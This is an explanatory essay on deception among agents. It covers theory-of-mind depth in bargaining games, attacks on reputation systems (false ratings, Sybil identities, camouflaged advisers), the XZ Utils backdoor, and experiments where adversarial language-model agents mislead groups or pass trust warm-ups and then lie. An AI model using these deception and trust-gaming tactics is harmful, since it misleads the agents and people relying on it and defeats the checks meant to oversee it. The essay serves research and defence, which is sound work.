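The receiver expects one of three simple senders, none of which models other agents. One makes offers at random. Of the other two, one wants to keep at least 0.1 of each unit and the other at least 0.5. Both start with an offer close to zero and raise it each time the receiver refuses, until they reach their limit. Against these two, the receiver should keep refusing until the offers are good enough. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept whatever it offers.

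The attacker is a sender that models this receiver. It has the same preferences as the two bargaining senders, so a receiver that recognised those preferences would hold out for more. The attacker opens with a fairly generous offer, which leads the receiver to conclude that the sender is random and stop bargaining. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, but the receiver keeps this belief until the end of the game. On average, a sender that wants at least 0.1 keeps about 40% more than the receiver expects, and one that wants at least 0.5 keeps about 70% more.

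The sender gains because the receiver doesn't know to bargain. Suppose the sender offers 0.4 in the first round and 0.1 in each of the other eleven, and the receiver accepts every time. The sender keeps 10.5 units and the receiver gets 1.5. The receiver would have expected about 6 from a truly random sender, which offers half on average. If the receiver had known to bargain, and had won an even split after six refusals, each side would have earned 3. That is twice what the receiver got and less than a third of what the sender kept.

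The reported percentages come from simulations in which the sender knows exactly what the receiver's initial beliefs are and how noisily it chooses. A sender that had to guess these would probably do worse.

### Why correct updating fails

The receiver calculates correctly. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) studies the same game with players that choose with very little noise, and with a receiver that starts by thinking the three simple senders equally likely. Under the paper's formula, with offers in steps of 0.1, a bargaining sender opens with 0.1 only about once in 22,000 games, because it prefers to offer nothing at first. A random sender does so once in 11 games. An opening offer of 0.1 is therefore about 2,000 times more likely to come from a random sender than from either of the others, and the receiver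 is right, given its hypotheses, to be 99.9% sure that the sender is random.

The low offers that follow do not undo this. A random sender is as likely to offer 0.1 eleven times in a row as to make any other particular series of eleven offers. The repeated offers look suspicious to a person only because a person can think of another explanation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, divides the receiver's confidence among the hypotheses it already has, so a hypothesis that starts at zero probability stays there regardless of the evidence.

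Suppose the receiver had also considered the hypothesis that the sender opens high and then repeats a low offer, and that this hypothesis predicted each offer with 90% probability. Its odds relative to the random hypothesis would then grow by a factor of 9.9 every round. Even if the receiver had initially given it a one-in-a-million chance, it would be the leading explanation after seven rounds.

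Even when Alon and colleagues made the players choose much more erratically, the receiver mistook the deceiver for a random sender, though with less confidence.

The beta trust score has the same weakness, because it models only a fixed rate of good conduct. More data make the estimate of that rate more precise, but the score still doesn't account for the agent's possible motives for behaving well.

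### Is the shallower agent bound to lose?

Alon, Barnby and colleagues describe shallower agents as doomed to manipulation by deeper ones, at least if they rely only on their models of others. They count the simple senders as depth −1, the receiver as depth 0 and the deceptive sender as depth 1. Their argument has four premises:

1. An agent can model only agents shallower than itself. To model an equal or a deeper one, it would have to model its own reasoning from the outside, which leads to paradoxes of self-reference.
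2. A deeper agent is therefore never among its hypotheses, so it can't work out what that agent intends.
3. The deeper agent can model the shallower one, and so can predict what it will conclude and do.
4. Their interests conflict, so the deeper agent gains by misleading the shallower one.

It seems to follow that the deeper agent will exploit the shallower one.

The limit on modelling follows from how the framework defines depth, but an agent can anticipate behaviour that it doesn't understand. For example, a receiver of depth 0 can add the pattern "opens high, then repeats a low offer" to its hypotheses without attributing any beliefs to the sender. This gives the receiver some protection, though a deceiver that modelled the improved receiver would presumably look for another pattern. The receiver could also notice that it is earning much less than it expected, even if it doesn't know why,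 and the same paper builds a detector on this.

In another game in the paper, two players play 12 rounds using one of two payoff tables, and only the row player knows which. Whatever one player wins, the other loses. A naive row player picks the row with the highest average payoff. This reveals the table, and the opponent then picks a column where it loses nothing. A row player that models this opponent starts with the other row. The opponent then infers the wrong table and picks a column where it loses 4 points a round. The average gap between the two players' rewards is 7 points.

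However, a deceiver that underestimates its victim can itself be exploited. An opponent that reasons one level deeper than the bluffer recognises the bluff and picks a third column, which earns it 2 a round at the bluffer's expense. The bluffer can't model such an opponent, so it attributes the unexpected choices to noise.

An agent can also lose money by overestimating the other party. In the paranoia paper, Alon and colleagues pair a receiver of depth 2 with senders of depth −1. This receiver expects a sender that pretends to be random, so it takes five rounds on average to recognise one that really is, whereas a receiver of depth 0 takes two. It also mistakes the bargaining senders for random ones and accepts most of their poor offers. They would have offered more if it had refused, but it never refuses often enough to discover this. The receiver's extra depth loses it money because it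 assumes that every partner is exactly one level shallower than itself, when these senders are three levels shallower. An agent that considered several depths might avoid this mistake.

A real adversary also needs evidence to build its model. In *Readable Minds* (2026), poker agents built on language models used strategic deception only when they could remember their opponents.

The argument assumes conflicting interests, so it applies only to some games. In *Higher-order Theory of Mind in the Tacit Communication Game*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) simulated pairs of agents that had to invent a way to communicate to reach a shared goal. The benefit of deeper reasoning depended on an agent's role, and some pairs cooperated better when they reasoned less deeply.

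Even when interests conflict, the advantage of depth levels off. In the simulated shop, a seller of depth 2 is so suspicious that a buyer of depth 3 has little opportunity to deceive it in new ways. Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2017), in *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction*, simulated a game in which an investor entrusts money to a trustee that may or may not return a fair share. A selfish trustee exploits an investor one level shallower than itself, while an investor one level deeper than the trustee detects the deception and invests less. Behaviour hardly changes once the investor's depth reaches 4. The rules of the game can also limit the advantage of depth. In the ultimatum game, a receiver of depth 2 can pretend to be more demanding than it is and win better offers from a deceptive sender, but this only reduces the sender's advantage, because the sender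 still makes the offers.

*Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) cites evolutionary work in which deception was stable only when agents cared about doing better than others, not when they cared only about their own payoffs. The deceptive sender in the ultimatum game cares only about its own payoff, yet it gains a lot from deception. These findings are compatible because deception can benefit an agent against one particular victim without lasting in a population that adapts to it.

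### Victims that learn from results

The argument also assumes that the victim decides by modelling the other agent. The victim could instead ignore motives and learn from its own results. Suppose it looks back at every round in which it relied on the other agent and works out how much better it would have done by refusing in all of them, then does the same for each of its other options. The total it could have gained from such replacements is its swap regret. Some learning algorithms guarantee that this regret, averaged over the rounds, shrinks towards zero.

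Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that if the victim has low swap regret, a strategist's long-run average payoff cannot exceed the Stackelberg value, however deeply the strategist reasons. The Stackelberg value is what the strategist would earn by announcing its strategy in advance, sticking to it and letting the victim respond in its own interest, so secrecy brings no lasting gain. If the victim has only two options, such as relying on an agent or not, a weaker and more common kind of learning gives the same guarantee. Low swap regret matters when the victim has more options. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learner without low swap regret, there is some game in which a strategist earns substantially more than the Stackelberg value, though the game in the proof gives the strategist very many options.

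*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that payoffs can approach this limit very slowly, so it may protect a victim little in a game of 12 rounds or against an adversary that wants one large betrayal. The same work notes that games with private information need stronger conditions, and a deceiver that hides its type is playing such a game. The limit can also allow the strategist a large payoff. In the ultimatum game, a sender that openly committed to offering a tenth every time would keep 0.9, since the receiver could do no better than accept.

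The strategist can always secure at least the Stackelberg value against a single no-regret learner, but *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which it earns less.

### What depth costs

Deeper reasoning takes exponentially more computation, which makes a long contest of mutual outguessing unlikely. This gives little protection to a victim that reasons at a shallow level. *AVCORP* (2026) describes a deceiver as operating one order above its target, so deceiving such a victim takes little computation.

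It is also unclear how much of the computational difficulty comes from the order of reasoning itself. *Parameterized complexity of theory of mind reasoning in dynamic epistemic logic* analyses the problem in a different formal system and finds that the order may not be what makes it intractable.

The argument from unequal depth therefore implies only that an agent relying solely on its model of others can't recognize a deeper deceiver. Whether the agent loses as a result depends on the game, how well the deceiver knows the agent, and whether the agent has another way to notice that something is wrong.

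### Shaping, persuasion and lying

An adversary can use *opponent shaping* to influence what a victim learns. Most learning algorithms treat other agents as a fixed part of the environment, but a shaping agent assumes that they are learning too. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes two main approaches. In the first, the agent uses the opponent's learning rule to calculate how its own actions will change the opponent's next update, and takes this into account when it updates itself. In the second, it learns how its actions affect the opponent by trial and error. *Leading the Pack* (2023) explains that the shaper plays a series of games against an opponent that updates after each one, and adjusts its own policy only after the series ends. It therefore learns to maximise its reward over the whole series, including the later games in which the opponent has already changed.

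Shaping does not require a false belief. A supplier could discount night-time orders until a customer's software had learned to order only at night, and then raise its night-time prices. The software would have been right about every discount it received. Alon, Barnby and colleagues class shaping as direct manipulation because it interferes with how the victim learns. A deceptive sender instead leaves the victim's reasoning intact and feeds it misleading evidence. Shaping need not be hostile, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies it to sustainable investment.

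*Persuasion by true statements* also changes beliefs and can benefit the persuader. If Anna has become a careful driver and shows Ben proof, he lends her the car because of a true belief, and she has not deceived him. But if she tells him only about the weeks in which she hit nothing, his overall belief may be false even though each statement is true. The formal definition would count this as deception if it also met the payoff conditions, because the definition depends on the belief rather than the statements that produced it.

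*Lying* does require a statement. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* defines it as saying something one believes to be false, intending someone else to believe it. The buyer who took the apple and the sender who opened with a generous offer never said anything, so neither lied. A lie can also fail to deceive anyone or bring no gain. In one of the games in *When Agents Lie* (2026), a group of language-model agents broke their commitments in 96.7% of trials and earned exactly the payoff of the game's Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

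## Manipulating reputation through reports and false identities

An adversary's own conduct can influence only the agents that deal with it or watch it, but its reports can also reach agents that have never met it. By acting as a witness, it can change what those agents believe about a third agent, and it does this best if it can predict which reports they will believe.

### False praise and false accusation

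*Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such, 2013) describes two ways witnesses can collude. In *ballot stuffing*, they praise an agent that doesn't deserve it, for example by rating sales that never took place. In *bad-mouthing*, they file false complaints against a victim.

False complaints are more powerful than false praise when observers set a high threshold. Suppose again that observers deal only with agents whose beta score is at least 0.8. At this threshold, it takes four good ratings to offset each complaint. A seller that cheated in ten of its 20 sales has a score of 0.5 and needs 33 false good ratings to qualify. An honest seller with 20 good ratings and no complaints has a score of 0.95, but five false complaints are enough to disqualify it.

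Agents can also withhold true reports. About 99% of ratings on eBay are positive, according to a figure cited by Such, who suggests that people hold back bad ratings for fear of getting one in return. An agent known to retaliate could therefore keep a good score without anyone lying on its behalf.

One countermeasure is to hide buyers' and sellers' identities from each other, so that colluding witnesses can't pick out their victim. This works less well against ballot stuffing, because a seller can still signal its identity to its accomplices, for instance by ending all its prices in an agreed decimal.

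### Weighing the witnesses

An observer can also keep track of which witnesses turn out to be right. Yu and Singh (2003), in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, give each witness a weight that starts at 1 and determines how much its testimony counts. After dealing with the agent in question, the observer compares each testimony with its own experience and multiplies that witness's weight by

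1 − (1 − β) × |testimony − experience|

Here β is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means a harsher penalty. At β = 0.5, a witness loses 40% of its weight if it rates an agent at 0.1 when the observer's own experience suggests 0.9.

They tested this on 100 simulated agents. Ten of them reported the opposite of what they had experienced, ten exaggerated slightly upwards, ten slightly downwards, and the rest were honest. Within 5,000 rounds, the average weight of the agents that reported the opposite had fallen to about 0.2. The average error in the observers' estimates fell from about 0.3 to less than 0.05 after 8,000 rounds. Asking more witnesses helped much less, with six instead of one reducing the error at 5,000 rounds only from 20% to 17%.

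Yu and Singh assume for simplicity that witnesses behave consistently, although they expect the method to work on witnesses that lie only to some agents or only some of the time. An adversary that understands the formula can join as a newcomer and lie in its first report. Weights start at 1 and can only fall, so that report counts as much as one from a witness that has always been right. The adversary can also tell small lies, since a witness that rates a mediocre agent at 0.55 instead of 0.5 loses only 2.5% of its weight.

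False accusations are especially hard to catch this way, because the observer corrects a witness's weight only after dealing with the agent the witness described. If the observer believes the accusation, it will avoid the accused and never find out that the witness lied.

### Lies that fit the listener

A simulation from the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and two other institutions shows how a witness might shape its lies to suit each listener. In Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2021), *A Reputation Game Simulation*, agents compete to be thought honest. They talk in pairs about the honesty of a third agent or of one of the two speakers. Each agent tells the truth at a fixed rate, and most visibly "blush" in 10% of their lies.

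An agent treats others as friends if they have recently spoken of it more favourably than its other acquaintances have, and as enemies if they have spoken of it less favourably. When it lies, it can promote its friends and disparage its enemies.

Most listeners in the game are wary of statements that differ greatly from what they already believe. A liar therefore guesses the listener's current opinion and reports a slightly different one. If Ben puts Carol's honesty at 0.7, someone who wants to harm her might tell him 0.6, because 0.1 would make him suspicious. This kind of lie requires a theory of mind, and so does detecting it. The most capable listeners check whether a statement is closer to what the speaker probably thinks or to a slightly distorted version of what the speaker believes the listener thinks.

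The agents' limited memory makes them easier to mislead. Each agent stores a separate beta curve for every agent in the game, itself included, but doesn't record how those opinions are connected. If Carol and Dan accuse each other of lying, an agent with a better memory could record that at most one of them is honest. These agents can only adjust their separate opinions of Carol and Dan, so they lose some of the information. Enßlin and colleagues report that such losses lead to echo chambers, self-deception and group opinions that stop changing. They also found that a speaker could convert a victim almost completely by repeatedly praising itself.

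They present the game as a proof of concept with exaggerated behaviours and caution that some effects may be artefacts of their modelling choices. They assign each agent its strategy at the start, so the results don't show whether an agent would discover these strategies by itself.

### Advisers who only pretend to be honest

A witness can camouflage itself by telling the truth to gain trust and only then lying. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, analysed this strategy mathematically and found that, although it may seem the most dangerous, it is far from the most harmful rating attack.

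In their model, an adviser has seen whether an agent behaved well or badly, and reports one or the other to a user. Before the report, the user considers both equally likely, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty. The value of the report is the amount of uncertainty it removes:

information leakage = H(observation) − H(observation | report)

H is the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits. A report from an adviser that is certain to be honest removes the whole bit of uncertainty. So does a report from an adviser that is certain to lie, because the user can believe the opposite. A report chosen by a coin flip removes none. An attack is more harmful when its reports give the user less information.

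The user knows what share of advisers are honest, but not which ones. The harm then depends on whether the user later finds out if a report was true. Suppose that 80% of advisers are honest and that each adviser gives five reports, so that fully honest advice would be worth 5 bits. The formulas of Wang and colleagues give these values, in bits:

| Attackers' conduct | User never learns whether reports were true | User always learns |
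|---|---|---|
| Always lie | 1.39 | 4.28 |
| Tell the truth three times, then lie | 3.56 | 4.28 |
| Mix truth and lies almost at random | 2.60 | 3.29 |

If the user never learns whether a report was true, the attacker can't gain trust by being honest early on. Early honesty only gives the user three true reports, so the attacker does the most harm by always lying.

If the user always learns the truth afterwards, the camouflaged attacker does exactly as much harm as one that lies from the start. In both cases, the first lie exposes the attacker, and the user can reverse everything it says from then on. The most harmful attacker stays unpredictable after its first lie. It tells the truth in its first report with probability 15/31, just under half. Once it has lied, it tells the truth or lies with equal probability, and it never tells the truth five times in a row.

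Wang and colleagues also analysed users who find out the truth with limited accuracy, relying partly on numerical approximation. In every case, the most harmful attacker was at least as likely to lie as to tell the truth in its first report. They also found that attackers must greatly outnumber honest advisers to make advice worthless to users with any hindsight. When each adviser gives five reports, there must be at least 31 attackers for every honest adviser.

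A subtler adversary may do less harm than a crude liar. An adviser that builds trust by telling the truth has to supply useful information, which can help a user who draws the right conclusions from it. But this result covers only advisers, not sellers that behave well before cheating. It also assumes that users know how attackers behave and use that knowledge perfectly, whereas a beta score doesn't use it.

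The measure also counts every report equally. An adviser that tells the truth about 400 trivial purchases and then lies about a house has given the user almost 401 bits of information, but the user may still lose the house. Camouflage is most dangerous when some reports matter much more than others, or when the observer handles evidence badly.

### One party with many identities

An attacker can create many witnesses without accomplices by running all the identities itself. Douceur (2002) named this attack in *The Sybil Attack*. Ordinary authentication doesn't prevent it. According to Such, a buyer can be certain which seller account it is talking to and still not know that the same agent runs another.

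Douceur proves four results about a network with no trusted authority to certify that each identity belongs to a different party. In such a network, newcomers can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving many hard puzzles at once.

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can pass as ρ members.
- If members test identities at different times, an attacker can reuse the same resources for each test and create as many identities as it likes.
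- If members accept anyone for whom q accepted identities vouch, a group of attackers that obtains q identities can vouch for an unlimited number of new ones.
- If honest members don't coordinate the times of their tests, even one attacker with minimal resources can obtain about C/q identities, where C is the number of honest members.

For example, suppose a network has 1,000 honest members and a newcomer needs 50 of them to vouch for it. An attacker can present a different identity to each group of 50 members and end up with 20 identities. A network designed to withstand 30% hostile identities can then withstand only 1.5% hostile parties. Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under assumptions that no large network could meet in practice.

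In a reputation system, a hundred good ratings may all come from one party. EigenTrust limits the damage because a ring of false identities gains standing only if someone outside the ring rates one of them well. The attacker could earn such a rating by having one identity serve outsiders honestly while it rates the others well. Making identities costly reduces the number an attacker can afford, but a rich attacker can still buy more than an honest agent needs.

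Recent registries for AI agents face the same problem. ERC-8004, a draft standard from 2025 for agents that find each other through the Ethereum blockchain, includes a public feedback registry that stores ratings without checking whether they are true. Reviewers don't have to prove that they paid for the work. The 2026 version prevents an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner could presumably still do so from an address that nobody has linked to the agent. The designers acknowledge that Sybil attacks can inflate an agent's reputation, and they expect users of the registry to decide whose ratings to count.

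### True reports that contradict each other

An adversary can also make honest witnesses contradict each other without filing any reports of its own. In Such's terminology, this is discrimination. Suppose an agent deals ten times with each of ten others. It is honest with the eight in group A and always cheats the two in group B. All ten report truthfully, so the pooled record contains 80 good acts and 20 bad ones, which gives a beta score of 81/102, or 0.79.

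Suppose the system adds a filter against bad-mouthing, which discards any report that differs greatly from most of the others. The two reports from group B look like slander, so the filter removes them and the score rises to 81/82, or 0.99. A new member of group B will then see an almost perfect score for an agent that will cheat it.

The conflict also makes the groups trust each other less as witnesses. A member of group B would rate the agent at 1/12, or 0.08, while a member of group A would rate it at 11/12, or 0.92. Under Yu and Singh's formula with β = 0.5, each would reduce the other's weight by about 42%. Group A will then pay less attention to group B's next warning about a dishonest seller, although nobody in group B has ever lied.

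Filters of this kind, Such points out, usually assume that unfair ratings are in the minority, and they can do more harm than good when this is false. In the example, the filter fails even though no ratings are unfair. The adversary only has to keep group B small enough that the group's reports look like outliers.

An observer could instead give more weight to witnesses that resemble it, so that a new member of group B would hear the warnings. But an adversary that expected this could create false witnesses that resemble its next victim.

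### Using a defence to expel an honest agent

Other defences can also help an accuser. Suppose an honest agent has 10,000 good acts and no bad ones. Under the plain beta score, an accuser would need 2,500 false complaints to bring the agent's score below 0.8. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, two in a row are enough. If the system expels agents that score below 0.8, an accuser with two identities can have this agent expelled.

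Salehi-Abari and White's AER model has a similar weakness, because each false complaint makes the next one harder to recover from, just as a real betrayal would.

A filter might discard two isolated complaints as outliers, but an accuser can also exploit the filter. Suppose the system expels any witness whose reports the filter has rejected three times. The adversary serves everyone well except Carol, whom it cheats three times. She complains truthfully each time, but the filter rejects her complaints as outliers, and the system expels her for lying. If the adversary also publicly accuses her of slander, the other customers will honestly say they have had no trouble with it. The adversary has made money from cheating Carol and removed the only witness against it.

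To do this deliberately, the adversary needs to predict what the other witnesses will believe and how the filter will treat Carol's reports. But a seller whose courier kept losing parcels in Carol's street would produce the same record by accident.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

The attack on XZ Utils, a set of free, open-source compression tools that many Linux systems use, combined a long period of honest work with pressure from accounts that may have been false. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project, which Lasse Collin maintained. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by Russ Cox, Jia Tan was a diligent and effective contributor for over two years and eventually became a maintainer. Jia Tan then used that position to hide a backdoor in a library that the remote-login program loads on several major Linux distributions.

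Other accounts had pressed Collin to hand over control. In June 2022, an account named Dennis Ens asked why he didn't pass on one of the two versions of XZ he looked after, since trying to maintain both meant doing neither well. Lucas (2024), who quoted this message on a Debian mailing list, wrote that a second account, Jigar Kumar, had also pressed Collin and was probably a fake person. Ens criticised how Collin was running the project rather than praising Jia Tan, which made handing it over look like the responsible thing to do.

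Collin had his own reasons to trust Jia Tan, who he said had "been helping a lot off-list". In *A backdoor in xz*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, helsleym (2024) points out that help given in private is harder for others to check.

In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that he found the backdoor after noticing that logins were using too much processing power on his test systems. Jia Tan's reputation played no part in the discovery. In Freund's measurements, a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without it. Part of the backdoor was in the packaged releases but not in the project's public source code. Most distributions had not yet adopted those releases, and the ones that had adopted them had mostly done so in pre-release versions.

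GitHub, which hosted the project, then suspended the accounts of both Jia Tan and Collin. *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor*, by Evan Boehs, calls Collin's suspension disgraceful and adds that GitHub's ban on the repository made it harder for people to check what Jia Tan had changed. GitHub reinstated Collin's account on 2 April 2024.

In *xz backdoor*, the maintainer, Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), lists as a fact that Jia Tan created and signed both releases containing the backdoor. It is less certain that the person behind the account acted knowingly. Freund considered whether someone had broken into the committer's computer, but thought this less likely because the committer had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

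The claim that Jia Tan intended to plant a backdoor from the beginning is also an inference. Two years of useful work are consistent with that explanation, but also with a contributor who became malicious later or an account that passed to someone else.

The evidence that the other accounts were part of the plan is circumstantial. Boehs notes that Kumar was never seen again, and that Ens never appeared outside discussions of XZ. We would expect this of false identities, but a real user with a single complaint might behave the same way. If one party controlled all three accounts, it was probably a belief-modelling adversary, since the messages could help it only by changing what Collin thought about his own work and about handing over the project.

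Nobody has publicly established who was behind Jia Tan. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, suspected that Jia Tan had sometimes travelled to an intelligence agency, based on the time zones on a few changes. Another developer, Joey Hess, objected that many of those changes listed Collin as the committer. Two days later, Colomar found a mistake in his analysis. The recent timestamps seemed to come from Collin's own work, which Jia Tan had reapplied without changing the dates.

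## Evidence from agents built on language models

Whoever ran the accounts that pressured Lasse Collin had to guess how a busy maintainer would react to their messages. Agents built on language models read and write ordinary prose, so similar messages might work on them, and they might learn to write such messages themselves. Researchers have tested both possibilities, though mostly with simpler adversaries than those in the game-theory papers. In many of the experiments, the adversary is a language model told to defend a wrong answer regardless of what the other agents think. These experiments can show that agents are easy to mislead, but they can't measure how much an adversary gains by working out what the agents believe.

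### How one stubborn agent sways a group

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied groups of agents that discuss a question over several rounds. They borrowed the Friedkin-Johnsen model from the social sciences, where researchers use it to explain how people revise their opinions in a discussion. Each agent's opinion is a set of probabilities for the possible answers, and it changes every round:

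new opinion = γ × (prior belief) + (1 − γ)α × (current opinion) + (1 − γ)(1 − α) × (weighted average of opinions in the group)

The prior belief is what the agent thought before it heard from anyone. A high γ makes the agent hold on to that belief, while a high α makes it resist its peers and stick to its current opinion. The weights in the last term add up to one and set how much attention the agent gives each of the others, so each weight works roughly like a trust score.

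If γ is 1/3 and α is 1/2, the agent gives equal weight to its prior belief, its current opinion and the group. In the long run its current opinion is itself a mixture of the other two, so the agent ends up influenced half by its prior belief and half by its peers. The peers' half is its peer susceptibility, ψ:

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

Suppose a group consists of five such agents and an attacker, and everyone hears everyone else. The honest agents start certain of the right answer, while the attacker always gives the same wrong one. If the honest agents give the attacker a weight of 0.2, they consider its answer about 7% likely after one round and 11% after two, and the figure levels off at about 17%.

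Abedini and colleagues measure the attacker's success by its share of the outcome, meaning how much of the group's final average opinion comes from the attacker's prior belief. In a fully connected group of N agents that give the attacker a weight of w, this is

share = 1/N + w(N − 1)ψ / (N(1 − ψ(1 − w)))

With six agents, a susceptibility of 0.5 and a weight of 0.2, the attacker's share of the average opinion is about 31%. This is higher than 17% because the average includes the attacker's own opinion. Raising the weight to 0.6 raises the share to about 48%, and the honest agents then consider the wrong answer 37.5% likely. The attacker needs a weight of more than two-thirds for its share to exceed that of all the other agents combined.

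An attacker in the right position doesn't need trust. Many systems are shaped like a star, with one agent in the middle (the hub) that passes messages to and from the rest. In the same example, an attacker at the hub has a share of 58%, whatever weight the others would like to give it, because they have nobody else to listen to. In a fully connected group, it could match that only if the honest agents gave it all their weight. At the edge of the star, with a weight of 0.2 from an honest hub, its share is 23%.

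These figures assume that honest agents partly hold on to their prior beliefs. If they don't (γ = 0), a single agent that never changes its mind eventually converts all the others, as long as they give it any weight. Lowering that weight only delays the result. A trust score therefore gives lasting protection only if agents also have some independent reason to keep their initial beliefs.

### Whether real agents behave this way

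Abedini and colleagues tested the model on groups of four, six or eight agents, using six language models. The agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and reported their probabilities after each round. Some questions tested common sense, and others asked which software tool suited a request. The researchers fitted the equation to the reported probabilities afterwards, and it accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the language model and the type of question.

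When they fitted it only up to the seventh round, it still accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. The fit may have been this close because there was little change left to predict, since opinions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, according to Abedini and colleagues.

The attacker in the main experiments received a random wrong answer and instructions to present it as its own belief, keep defending it and rebut the other agents. It could reply to their arguments, but its aim never depended on what they thought of it, so it was a static malicious agent. Using only questions that all the honest agents got right when no attacker was present, the researchers counted how often an honest agent started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. On average, this happened 65% of the time with the attacker at the hub of a star, 33% in a fully connected group and 24%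 with the attacker at the edge of a star. The formula predicts the same order, although it measures a share of opinion rather than the number of changed answers.

Larger groups generally resisted attackers better, but adding agents couldn't fully offset the effect of an attacker at the hub. Instructions that made honest agents more stubborn and persuasive also helped, except with the smallest language model, Ministral-3-14B, where resistance hardly improved.

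In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) put one adversary into debates between language models to persuade the others with coherent, confident and misleading arguments. This lowered accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding more agents or more rounds of debate did not reliably help. Two common ways of improving a model's answers, choosing the best of several drafts and looking up documents, could make matters worse by making bad arguments seem more credible. Kraidia and colleagues describe their adversary as strategically designed, but an agent can argue confidently without working out what each listener believes.

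An agent can have this effect without a hostile purpose. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three non-adversarial models debated diagnoses of plants in photographs. Grok-4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate, but Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when changing its own verdict. Winning arguments is therefore poor evidence of reliability. It is also poor evidence of manipulation, because an honest but overconfident agent can look just like the attacker in the other two studies.

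### Passing the test and then lying

Abedini and colleagues built a trust system to reduce the weight that other agents give the attacker, a defense suggested by the opinion model. The system's owner asks some questions whose answers it already knows and scores each agent on its first reply, before the others can influence it. Every message then carries its sender's score, and recipients must follow the trust-weighted majority. Agents can see the scores of those they hear from, but never their own.

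The owner can set the scores in two ways, which can also be combined. In the *warm-up* version, agents answer ten test questions, and each agent's score is the square of the fraction it got right, so an agent that gets 80% right scores 0.64. Scores then stay fixed for the rest of the run. In the *random-check* version, every agent starts at 0.5, and the owner adjusts the scores after a random fifth of the real questions.

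Abedini and colleagues then tried an attacker that answers correctly during the warm-up and lies afterwards. The table shows how often attackers turned a right answer into a wrong one, as a percentage averaged over the three positions.

| Attacker and defence | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lies, no defence | 49 | 22 | 19 | 9 | 10 |
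| Always lies, random checks | 35 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Always lies, warm-up | 21 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Honest in warm-up, warm-up only | 78 | 61 | 83 | 95 | 46 |
| Honest in warm-up, warm-up and random checks | 36 | 8 | 35 | 15 | 17 |

The warm-up worked with every model against the attacker that always lied. Random checks worked with four of the five models, but the attacker did better than before with the fifth, MiniMax-M2.5, although Abedini and colleagues write that the defence helped consistently.

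The same defence backfired against the attacker that behaved honestly during the warm-up. With GPT-OSS-120B, the attacker's success rate rose from 9% without a trust system to 95% with one. Adding random checks reversed much of the harm, but with three of the five models the attacker still did better than with no trust system.

This jump is larger than the opinion model predicts. Suppose the attacker gets every warm-up question right and honest agents get 80% right. In a fully connected group of six, each honest agent then hears one peer with a score of 1 and four with a score of 0.64, so the attacker has 28% of the total weight. At a susceptibility of 0.5, that raises the attacker's share of the outcome only from 31% to 35%. The agents had instructions to treat the scores as the main factor in their decisions, and perhaps they simply deferred to whoever had the highest score.

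This attacker is a scripted adversary in the terms used here, although Abedini and colleagues call it adaptive. It tells the truth for ten questions and then lies, and it can't react to its trust score because it never sees the score. It also knows when the warm-up takes place. Abedini and colleagues regard the test as a worst case because an attacker in a real network would not have this information.

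In another respect the attacker is rather weak, because after the warm-up it lies on every question, including the ones the owner checks. An attacker that needed to lie on only one question could answer the rest honestly. Since the owner checks a random fifth of the questions, that lie would have a four in five chance of going unchecked. Abedini and colleagues mention attackers that target specific decisions as a problem for future work.

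### What an agent gives away when it trusts

In these experiments, trust determines whose answer an agent believes, but it can also determine what information the agent discloses. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, paired an agent that holds sensitive information with another that needs some of it for a task. For example, a project manager preparing a budget asks for the cost of the team's salaries and needs only the total, but the other agent may also give names, individual salaries or home addresses. Xu and colleagues counted how often an agent disclosed sensitive information beyond the minimum the task required.

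They set the level of trust themselves, at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and ran 1,488 conversations based on 19 invented scenarios. These are the over-disclosure rates with one of the three software frameworks they used to connect the agents:

| Stated trust | DeepSeek | Qwen | GPT | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 13% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 37% | 34% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 56% | 41% | 71% |

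The framework mattered too. With another one, AutoGen, DeepSeek disclosed too much in 38% of conversations even at the lowest level of trust.

The increase is partly a product of the experiment's design, because the trust setting also adjusted how strictly the agent refused requests and how much detail it gave. We therefore can't tell how much of the increase came from trust itself. Xu and colleagues also claim that higher trust made the agents better at their tasks. But the success rates they give for Llama-3-8B, 5% at low trust and 71% at high trust, are identical to its over-disclosure rates, so it isn't clear that they measured the two separately.

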